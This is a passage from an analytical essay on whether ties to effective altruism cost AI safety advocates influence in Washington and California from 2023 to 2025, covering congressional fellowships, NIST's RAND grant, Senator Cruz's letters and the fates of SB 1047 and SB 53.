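Advocates had also gained a presence in Congress. Politico found that, besides the fellows working for Schumer's three lieutenants, the Horizon Institute had placed one with Senator Richard Blumenthal, who co-wrote the licensing proposal. The institute had placed others with the House Science and Senate Commerce committees and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Open Philanthropy expected fellows to help draft legislation, and photographs showed at least two of them inside the closed Senate AI forum that September. Critics called the arrangement a conflict of interest. The offices that commented said fellows worked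 under supervision or had limited involvement. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan.

Meanwhile, Alstott had been promoting his own licensing proposal. In April he told contacts that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made this request because the document wasn't final.

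Congressional hearings followed a similar pattern. Matheny (2023) warned a Senate committee about AI and biological weapons on 8 March, and he and Dewey Murdick of CSET, the Georgetown think tank, testified to the House Science Committee in June. Murdick was also one of the other two witnesses when Alstott presented his six requests at a Senate hearing in September (U.S. Senate, 2023). Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

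In November a Future of Life Institute staff member approached Representative Ted Lieu at a film screening on Capitol Hill and urged him to restrict open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to run. Lieu was noncommittal, and told Politico afterwards that he wasn't sure AI posed threats on the scale that such groups described. Congress passed neither Blumenthal's licensing scheme nor Alstott's. The year's official gains all came from presidents, prime ministers and their departments, which can act quickly but can also reverse policy just as quickly, as Trump did with Biden's order in January 2025.

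### How much ChatGPT explains

AI safety advocates were testifying, drafting policy and taking up posts within months of FTX's bankruptcy, so the collapse did not shut them out of government. Whether they would have achieved even more without the fraud is much harder to test, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 created a sudden demand for advice on AI. UKAuthority described the British taskforce as a response to growing awareness of such systems and concern about them. Two years before publishing his list in April 2023, Muehlhauser had written that it was difficult to know which policy goals would help. He published the list because, after the recent advances in AI, many people were asking him for ideas. Those requests would probably have come whatever had happened to Bankman-Fried, so a rise in the number of meetings or hearings can't be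 used to measure the fraud's effect on the political influence of AI safety.

The share of attention going to EA-linked experts is a better guide than the total to whether the FTX collapse reduced their influence. ChatGPT explains why officials wanted advice, but not why they took so much of it from people with EA ties when they had alternatives. Suresh Venkatasubramanian had just helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies the harms of existing systems, attended the Senate forum in September. If EA ties had become a serious liability in Washington, invitations should have shifted towards people like them. Yet RAND and CSET supplied two of the three witnesses at Alstott's hearing.

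I would not lean heavily on one hearing, and a proper comparison would also need figures from before November 2022.

A lack of alternatives may also have hidden some distrust of EA. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, told Politico for *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that technologists who disagreed with EA had no funding or organisations to help them make their case. Congressional offices were short of technical staff, and Horizon offered them specialists paid by someone else, so an office with doubts about EA might still have accepted a fellow.

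### Networks older than the scandal

Many of the people who gained influence in 2023 were already in place when FTX failed. Matheny had urged an EA audience to take government jobs in 2017, arguing that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. He worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Open Philanthropy described the fellowship that became Horizon's in a document it last updated in August 2022, three months before the bankruptcy.

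Such a network can remain effective for some time after its reputation suffers. Officials who had worked with Matheny or Alstott had their own reasons to trust them, whatever they thought of Bankman-Fried. Other officials may not have known about the EA connection. Politico's investigation of the fellows appeared only in the autumn of 2023, and its report on RAND's part in the executive order came out in mid-December, more than six weeks after Biden signed the order.

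Later appointments are therefore a better test of stigma than the 2023 placements. Open Philanthropy told Politico that its spending on Horizon's fellows would depend on how many fellows and host offices chose to extend for another year. If an office declined to extend after its staff read about EA, that would be evidence of reputational damage. In one early case, the Senate Commerce Committee instead hired its fellow full-time.

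### From the OpenAI crisis to Seoul

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman 18 days after Biden signed the order and 15 days after the Bletchley summit ended, so the gains up to that point are not evidence of how much damage the dismissal did. The controversy soon reached CSET, one of the network's main institutions. Axios (2023) interviewed Murdick about CSET's role in policy because, according to press reports, a paper that Helen Toner had co-written there was one source of tension between Altman and the board.

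Some work still continued in April 2024, when the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher with long-standing ties to EA, head of AI safety at the American institute. The same month, Senator Reed's office (2024) published a letter on catastrophic AI risk, which warned that frontier models would keep making it easier for less sophisticated attackers to do harm and cited Biden's order as expressing the same concern.

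At the Seoul summit that May, ten countries and the European Union agreed to work towards an international network of safety institutes. Sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. These promises were voluntary, but they went further than anything companies had accepted at Bletchley. South Korea had agreed to co-host the Seoul meeting during the Bletchley summit, before Altman's dismissal. Seoul is therefore better evidence that governments kept to an existing plan than that they would have started a new one.

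## Evidence of lost access and credibility in Washington, 2023 to 2025

People in Washington objected fairly often to AI safety advocates' ties to effective altruism between the autumn of 2023 and the end of 2025. These objections seem to have put only one specific thing at risk, a planned research grant to RAND, and it is unclear whether RAND lost the money.

The table sorts the main cases by result. A lost outcome is a job, grant, meeting or policy that advocates would otherwise have got. An added cost means that an attack forced them to spend time or money, or to be more cautious.

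| Case | Who objected | Role of EA in the objection | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's planned grant to RAND, December 2023 | Six leaders of the House Science Committee | Unnamed outsiders say it worried members and staff | NIST said it was considering a competition | Possible lost outcome |
| Licences for advanced AI, 2024 | Members of Congress, after industry lobbying | None that they stated | Congress passed no licensing law | Lost outcome, probably for other reasons |
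| Horizon fellows and related groups, 2023–24 | Ethics specialists, then Senator Ted Cruz | Cruz named it in one letter | Demands for records | Added cost |
| Subpoenas to nonprofits, 2025 | OpenAI | None that it stated | Legal demands, fear of retaliation | Added cost |
| Paul Christiano's appointment, March–April 2024 | Unnamed NIST staff, according to unnamed sources | The main reason | He got the job | Talk without visible effect |
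| Attacks on Anthropic and EA donors, late 2025 | White House advisers | One complaint among several | Anthropic kept its government approval | Talk without visible effect |

### The RAND grant

On 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, NIST officials told House Science Committee staff that they intended to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups. According to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, the officials had not announced a competition for the money. They didn't mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

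Six members of the committee wrote to NIST on 14 December to complain. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists them as the Republican chair, Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and four subcommittee leaders, including Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte. They objected to the lack of competition and to the quality of research from outside AI safety groups, which they said often "fail to provide evidence of their claims". The main text of the letter did not name RAND, but a footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

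The evidence about EA comes from two unnamed Politico sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company. Both said that RAND was one of the two groups, and that members and staff were concerned about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy and its growing focus on existential risk. Neither source was speaking for the committee, and the policy professional worked in an industry with its own interest in AI rules. The members' stated complaints would also have applied to a think tank with no EA money.

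NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions. If NIST had been about to fund RAND without a competition, RAND lost that advantage, and RAND's EA ties may have contributed to the loss.

Half of the members who had criticised NIST's plans still supported the new AI Safety Institute, whatever they thought of RAND. Ten weeks later, Stevens and Obernolte led a request for an extra $10 million to establish it, which Lofgren also signed (*Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024). They wanted to expand the kind of testing that AI safety advocates had asked for, and the money was partly for experts in red-teaming and in measuring what models can do. Senators Young, Heinrich and Rounds, whose offices had all hosted Horizon fellows, led a matching letter with Senator Maria Cantwell.

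### Why Congress cooled on licensing

The proposal to license advanced AI companies lost ground in 2024. Politico described a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict rules would let China take the lead from America. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's efforts successful, and pointed to the lack of progress on AI legislation.

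Representative Ted Lieu said in 2023 that cutting-edge AI "freaked" him out, but in 2024 he told Politico that he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop. Obernolte, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, said in April that licences were "the wrong path" and that his colleagues had become more realistic about AI. Neither man gave EA as a reason.

They had plausible reasons to reject licensing on its merits. Obernolte has a computer science degree and did graduate research on AI. According to the Press Herald, he has said many times that the biggest risk is not an army of evil robots, and that he worries more about privacy, competition and AI's influence on behaviour. Critics of EA such as Deborah Raji thought licences would entrench the largest companies. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* noted that Jack Clark, a co-founder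 of Anthropic, said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic was among the companies with the closest EA ties, so opposition to licensing is a poor sign of hostility to EA. Lobbyists may have used the EA connection against the idea in private, but the arguments they made in public are enough to explain why some members changed their minds.

Obernolte's later record also makes lasting distrust less likely. In December 2024 he and Lieu published a 255-page report for a bipartisan House task force on AI. Republican leaders did not renew the task force, and Congress largely ignored its recommendations. A senior Republican aide, quoted anonymously in *The Hill Republican who could get a deal* (2026), called the report "somewhat outdated" because it dated from the Biden administration. The aide could have blamed EA anonymously but cited the change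 of administration instead.

In 2026 Obernolte drafted a bill that could combine preemption of state AI laws with safety checks on advanced models, according to Politico's *The Hill Republican who could get a deal on AI*. That July he introduced the amended FRONTIER Act. He had signed the complaint to NIST and rejected licensing, but was still willing to write rules for frontier AI. This doesn't show that he trusted EA-linked groups, since a legislator can take up a problem without working closely with its best-known advocates. Many of those advocates had also opposed preemption, so his bill wasn't a clear victory for them.

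### The Horizon fellows and Cruz's letters

The first objections to the Horizon fellowships were about conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight told Politico in October 2023 that fellows should not draft legislation on subjects where their backers stood to gain. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the programme. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a supposedly separate foundation.

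Open Philanthropy's critics could point to an August 2022 document in which it said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's own page about the fellowship no longer included that language by the time Politico looked.

On 1 July 2024, Cruz wrote to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department about staff paid by outside groups. In the letter to Commerce, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, he cited Politico's story and called Dustin Moskovitz a leader of the "Effective Altruism" movement. He asked for the names, duties and written agreements of all such staff within two weeks.

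This is one of the clearest cases of a senior politician using the EA link against people in government, although EA was only part of Cruz's complaint. He made similar accusations about Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and described it all as large technology companies shaping policy from the inside. In a footnote, he also objected to Paul Christiano's former job at OpenAI but didn't mention his EA ties.

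In September Cruz asked RAND to identify every employee, fellow and consultant who had worked with or for the federal government, and to list its federal grants and contracts on AI and misinformation since January 2021, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Two months later he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent. In the passages quoted in *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he accused the Centre of focusing on "left-wing social policy" and did not mention EA.

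Answering such letters takes staff time and probably lawyers. The letters may also have made some officials more careful about whom they met. Yet Cruz's complaints are good evidence that these groups still had access in November 2024, a year after the OpenAI board crisis. He wrote that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the departments of Defense and Commerce, citing a *New York Post* report from March 2024, five months after Politico had exposed the programme. He also noted that the Centre had spoken at a Senate AI forum, lobbied policymakers in person and joined the AI Safety Institute's consortium, and that NIST had cited it several times in draft guidance on misuse.

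The Washington Examiner reports that in 2025, after critics had accused him of a conflict of interest, Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of one. He may have had to do this to stay in politics, but it gave critics a reason to drop one of their better arguments.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

By October 2025 OpenAI had subpoenaed seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that OpenAI wanted the groups' communications about Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Encode's communications about its support for California's SB 53.

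OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that several organisations had opposed the company's restructuring after Musk sued over it. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. Kwon said this raised questions about who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the subpoenas did not seem "great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk.

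The subpoenas were a burden, but Kwon said he suspected Musk's influence, not EA's. OpenAI is also a private company, so its actions aren't evidence that any official had stopped listening to the nonprofits. Newsom had signed SB 53 the month before. The clearest effect was fear of retaliation, which led many nonprofit leaders whom Zeff contacted after the subpoenas and a round of White House criticism to speak only anonymously.

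### Christiano's appointment at NIST

In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign if Christiano joined the AI Safety Institute. They feared that his association with EA and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. This is the clearest case from these years of people opposing someone mainly because of his ties to EA.

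The sourcing is thin, however. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST. One also complained that NIST had rushed the hiring. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, called Christiano "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI, work that Biden's order had assigned to NIST. But he understood why scientists accustomed to careful measurement might be uneasy about tests for hypothetical dangers. Some of the reported discomfort may therefore have been more about scientific method than EA.

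Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety despite the controversy, as NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* confirmed on 16 April. VentureBeat had already asked her for comment, so she or her office very likely knew about the objections. Ars Technica found no public statement from NIST staff that they might leave. The Commerce Department does not discuss staffing, so someone may have resigned quietly.

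### Sacks against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit a company, in this case supposedly by burdening smaller rivals with paperwork. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

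Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, said more directly that the EA and AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry about its lost influence and credibility (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). His statement comes close to an official endorsement of the claim that reputational damage reduced AI safety's influence, but he is a political opponent who benefits if people believe it. Krishnan also accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in" laws for the whole country. He and Sacks could both be right if advocates had lost influence in the White House and gained it in the states.

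In November Sacks went further and blamed EA donors for Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks had relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimates that a small circle of donors has put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Sacks also pointed to a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll doesn't show that donors caused the gap. Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern about the risks.

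The White House had several other reasons to dislike Anthropic. The company had opposed Trump's plan to block state AI laws, and its chief executive had once likened him to a "feudal warlord". It had also hired several people from Biden's administration, which had aggravated Trump officials working on AI, according to Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. One of them, Benjamin Buchanan, had come to the Biden White House from CSET, so this partisan grievance also overlapped with the EA network. Sacks said the "real issue" was Anthropic's agenda to bring in "Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) attributed the feud to a disagreement about how dangerous the technology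 was.

Anthropic kept its access to government that autumn despite all this. Sacks denied targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use. But Anthropic had to work harder at its relations with Republicans. By June it had spent months looking for a head of government relations and was close to hiring a Republican. In October Dario Amodei published a statement stressing his agreement with Vice-President JD Vance.

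### Refusals that leave no record

Refused meetings rarely leave a record. Even an advocate who learns that a meeting was refused because of EA may keep quiet, since publicising the refusal could make other offices wary too. Sacks and Cruz, by contrast, wanted their attacks to be read. The public record therefore contains far more attacks than refusals, and it probably understates how often advocates lost access.

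Attacks on AI safety groups may also be a response to their strength. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, told Zeff he thought Sacks was worried because the movement was growing. Zeff similarly suggested the attacks might be a sign that safety groups were succeeding. Both readings are plausible, but politicians also attack groups that are already weak.

The published stories are less independent than they look. Cruz cited Politico's investigation of the fellows, and VentureBeat's reporter said Politico's coverage prompted her own articles on EA in Washington. If Politico had focused on a different lobby, the record would probably contain fewer complaints about EA, even if officials privately distrusted it just as much.

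The same reporter's interviews in January 2024 suggest that experts' opinions of EA varied widely. The head of AI research at a cybersecurity training institute knew of EA but saw it mainly as an ethical AI organisation. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, wanted safeguards on AI but scorned "self-promoted 'effective altruists'" and stressed that his company had taken no philanthropic money. Someone like Beall could refuse to work with an EA-funded group and still support many of its policies, which would reduce the group's access without necessarily reducing support for those policies.

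The Washington Examiner used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain documents about Buchanan's hiring, and similar requests could uncover what NIST officials wrote about RAND and Christiano at the time. Congress is exempt from the act, so it will be much harder to find out why its members and staff declined meetings.

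## The defeat of California's SB 1047

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill meant to stop advanced AI from causing catastrophes. The evidence suggests that industry pressure explains the veto better than EA stigma does. However, opponents of the bill had spent the summer publicising its backers' ties to EA, and hostility to EA probably helped to rally some of the opposition.

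### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It covered models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that computing power, so the bill was aimed at future systems.

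SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included similar harm by a model acting on its own, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious or violent crime.

Under the version that the Legislature passed, which CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) summarises, the developer of such a model had to:

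- be able to shut the model down promptly, before starting to train it;
- write a safety and security protocol and give the attorney general access to the full text;
- keep the model out of use if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the attorney general, who could sue.

The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to vet customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve changes to the definition of a covered model.

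In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, meaning they help develop and promote it. One of SB 1047's three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the Open Philanthropy grantee that had organised the 2023 extinction statement. The others were Encode Justice, a youth movement, and Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group. By June the registered supporters ranged from AI safety groups such as Redwood Research to the state council of the Service Employees International Union. Elon Musk had called Wiener an "utter scumbag" but later backed the bill too.

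### Amendments and votes

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The next month the Assembly privacy committee made audits compulsory, but it also limited the shutdown duty, which had been a major worry for open-source developers, to copies of a model that the developer controlled. The committee deleted an exemption for developers who could certify a model as harmless before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce had called that exemption a catch-22 because developers cannot test a model before it exists.

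Wiener also worked on amendments with Anthropic. The bill that reached Newsom no longer created a state enforcement division, and it limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", a standard that supporters said echoed existing law (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED that the bill had become "watered down". Anthropic cautiously supported the amended bill, while Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

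The Assembly passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August. The Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day. Opponents had been using the EA label for at least six weeks by then, but the bill still passed both houses. The label may have lost the bill some votes, since the number of senators against it rose from one in May to nine. But the number in favour fell by only two, and industry lobbying and criticism from Congress also grew over those months.

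### How opponents used the EA link

Attacks on the bill's EA ties appeared mostly on social media and in opinion journalism. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, responded to a list of EA-affiliated supporters with "EA just doing EA things". The same article described EA as controversial when explaining who funded the Center for AI Safety.

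On 19 July Pirate Wires, a technology publication, reported that the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded an AI safety compliance company. Critics said the company might profit from the bill, and Hendrycks announced that he would divest. This conflict-of-interest complaint would also have embarrassed a sponsor with no EA ties.

The policy writer Dean W. Ball made the fullest case a week before the Assembly vote, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He argued that Wiener had been close to effective altruists for years through the campaign to build more housing. Open Philanthropy had given that campaign about $5 million, including $500,000 to a group that sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. Wiener then turned to Hendrycks and his Center, which Ball said had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had drafted SB 1047 "in all but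 name". Ball thought that Sacramento had made the mistake of listening to a single camp, which Washington had avoided by bringing more than 150 people with a wide range of views into the Senate's AI forums.

Grants to a housing group are weak evidence about why a senator holds his views on AI. The bill also had organized opponents. By mid-June, 19 businesses and trade associations had registered outright opposition to it, including the Flasher Barricade Association and the California Land Title Association. Probably few of them were motivated by a dislike of effective altruism.

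Ball's essay objected to what effective altruists believe, especially about open-source AI, and to their influence over legislators. It mentions neither FTX nor the OpenAI board, and he could have written much the same piece if neither scandal had happened. The libertarian magazine *Reason*, which published *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, came closer to using the FTX fraud against the bill. Its coverage named Sam Bankman-Fried among the billionaires behind the AI safety movement.

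Businesses made different arguments in their formal letters. Committee staff quoted at length from the objections of the Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and neither passage mentions EA. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) began its 2 August letter to Wiener by granting that he wanted to protect Californians, but argued that his bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in AI. The firm and its allies may have talked about EA in private meetings, but in writing they apparently expected other arguments to work better on legislators.

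### The other arguments against the bill

Many opponents thought the bill would make it too risky to publish open-source models. Anyone can modify such a model after its release, and the Chamber of Commerce argued that developers could become liable for uses they had no power to prevent. Wiener's amendments exempted copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty, but developers still had to assess what others might do with a released model.

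Liability also worried companies with closed models. *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, attributed the whole fight to an industry that did not want regulation and especially did not want to pay for harms its models caused.

The Markup (2024) reported that opponents also emphasised compliance costs, which they said could cripple start-ups and damage the state's economy. The $100 million threshold is a strong argument against this, because few start-ups could afford to train a covered model. But start-ups that built on other companies' models might still suffer if the bill discouraged large companies from releasing them.

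Critics also objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its dangerous uses. The Chamber of Commerce made this argument in June, and Newsom made a version of it in September.

Several Democrats in Congress wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Newsom and the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, urging state legislators to vote no. Rivas voted yes, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Ro Khanna and Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, which Pelosi called "ill informed". Wiener replied that Congress was paralysed on technology, so a veto would leave the most powerful AI companies under no binding restrictions, as Roll Call (2024) reported.

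Lofgren had signed the House Science Committee's complaint to NIST about AI safety research, so she may have had doubts about the field behind SB 1047. Pelosi may have had a more personal motive. White and Korte (2024) reported in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* that many people saw her intervention as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who wanted her seat in Congress and might have to compete for it with Pelosi's daughter.

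### What Newsom said

In mid-September, with the bill on his desk, Newsom discussed it at Salesforce's conference with the software company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, a close friend. He said that California dominated AI and that he did not want to lose that position. Signing the wrong bills over several years, he said, could seriously harm the state's competitiveness. He also said he felt responsible for addressing "some of those more extreme concerns that I think many of us have". He evidently did not regard fear of catastrophe as a fringe obsession.

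Newsom may have been less decided than his critics assumed. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) describes him watching two AI experts argue backstage about whether he should sign. He said the outcome on a bill like this depended on how persuasive the last caller had been. If he meant that literally, it mattered a great deal who called him.

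The veto message is more about the bill's design. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons:

- A threshold based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- The bill ignored whether an AI system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system.
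- Regulation should rest on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

Newsom's complaint that the bill didn't cover smaller models is odd, because opponents had warned about the burden on start-ups, and covering smaller models would have made that burden heavier. This and his remarks at the conference suggest that he left some of his concerns out of the veto message.

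Newsom accepted only part of the opposition's case, however. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He also contradicted the House Democrats who had lobbied him by saying that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress failed to act.

Newsom's veto message calls the bill "well-intentioned" and does not mention the sponsors, effective altruism (EA), longtermism or anyone's funding. His silence is only weak evidence against stigma, because a governor who distrusted the sponsors would have had little reason to say so in an official document. He also praised the US AI Safety Institute for its evidence-based work, which makes it less plausible that his demand for evidence was a coded criticism of AI safety research. The institute's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano,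 whose ties to EA had caused a public row that spring. If Newsom knew this, he did not regard such ties as disqualifying.

### Was stigma decisive, useful or incidental?

Nobody has produced evidence that stigma was decisive, meaning that Newsom would have signed the same bill if its sponsors had no EA ties. He very likely knew about those ties, because the bill's opponents publicized them loudly, but this does not show that they influenced his decision. White and Korte's detailed account of the veto mentions EA only once, to describe a non-profit that supported the bill. They attribute the veto to the state's dependence on taxes from the technology industry, Newsom's friends and donors in that industry, and his possible run for president.

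There is better evidence that the label helped organise opposition. It gave Tan, Ball and others a simple explanation of who was behind the bill and why technology workers should resist it. The sponsors also felt a need to respond. Before the Assembly vote, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm told KQED that people could support the bill without believing that an AI might wake up and kill everyone. Wiener admitted to Reason that he had not appreciated how "toxic" the division over AI was. But the trade associations and large companies had their own lobbyists and reasons to fight the bill. Google and Facebook together spent almost $800,000 lobbying in California on this bill and dozens of other matters in the first half of 2024.

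The simplest explanation for the veto is economic interest. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Ron Conway, who opposed SB 1047, had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. Andreessen Horowitz hired a Newsom confidant, Jason Kinney, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. The bill's sponsors also blamed the industry's power, but their account is weaker evidence because losing to billionaires is less embarrassing than losing because of their own reputation.

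Technology bills without prominent EA backers offer a rough check on how the bill might have fared without the label.

| Bill | Opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators in heavy driverless trucks, 2023 and 2024 | The governor's business office, in 2023 | Newsom vetoed both bills |
| AI discrimination, 2024 | Nearly 100 companies | Failed in the Legislature |
| AI discrimination, 2025 | Technology companies | The author held it back |
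| Connecticut's AI bill, 2024 | Governor Ned Lamont | Died after he threatened a veto |
| Limits on "addictive feeds" for children, 2024 | Technology trade groups | Newsom signed it |

The truck bills are the most useful comparison. The Teamsters, a powerful union that did not need EA money, backed both, and Newsom vetoed the second the day before he vetoed SB 1047. According to 404 Media, his business office told reporters that it had opposed the 2023 bill to encourage innovation and jobs. KQED and Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) describe similar resistance to the discrimination bills, and Pluribus News cited Lamont and Newsom as examples of technology-friendly governors at odds with their legislatures. Newsom did sign the limits on children's feeds despite industry opposition, but that bill dealt with a harm familiar to most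 parents and did not threaten the companies building frontier AI in his state.

Accounts from Newsom's staff could settle more of this, especially if they describe what Kinney, Conway and the House Democrats told him in September. Arguments about Open Philanthropy's money would suggest that stigma played a role, while arguments about tax revenue would count against it. The nine senators who voted no could also say what, if anything, changed their minds.

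The best test of whether ties to EA contributed to SB 1047's defeat would be an equally demanding frontier-AI bill whose sponsors had no connection to EA. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is not a good test because it required less than SB 1047.

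## SB 53 and the state laws that followed

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The same senator wrote both bills, and much the same coalition backed them, so the new law looks like at least a partial recovery of political influence. It contained well under half of SB 1047's requirements, and much of what remained was already common practice at the leading AI companies. Illinois legislators imposed a duty in 2026 that California had dropped, which is a stronger sign of growing influence.

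### From the veto to a signature

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on regulating frontier models. He chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, to lead the working group that wrote it. In its final report, in June 2025, the group recommended more transparency from developers, a system for reporting incidents, stronger whistleblower protections and independent evaluation. It described the evidence for some severe risks, including AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control, as unclear but growing.

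Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May, but the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) shows that the Assembly added the frontier-model rules later, so the unanimous vote is little evidence of support for them. The Senate approved the finished bill 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 votes in favour in the Assembly. SB 1047 had won 30 votes in the Senate and 48 in the Assembly. SB 53 was much milder, and it won eleven more votes in the Assembly and one fewer in the Senate. The Legislature passed both bills, but the governor signed only SB 53.

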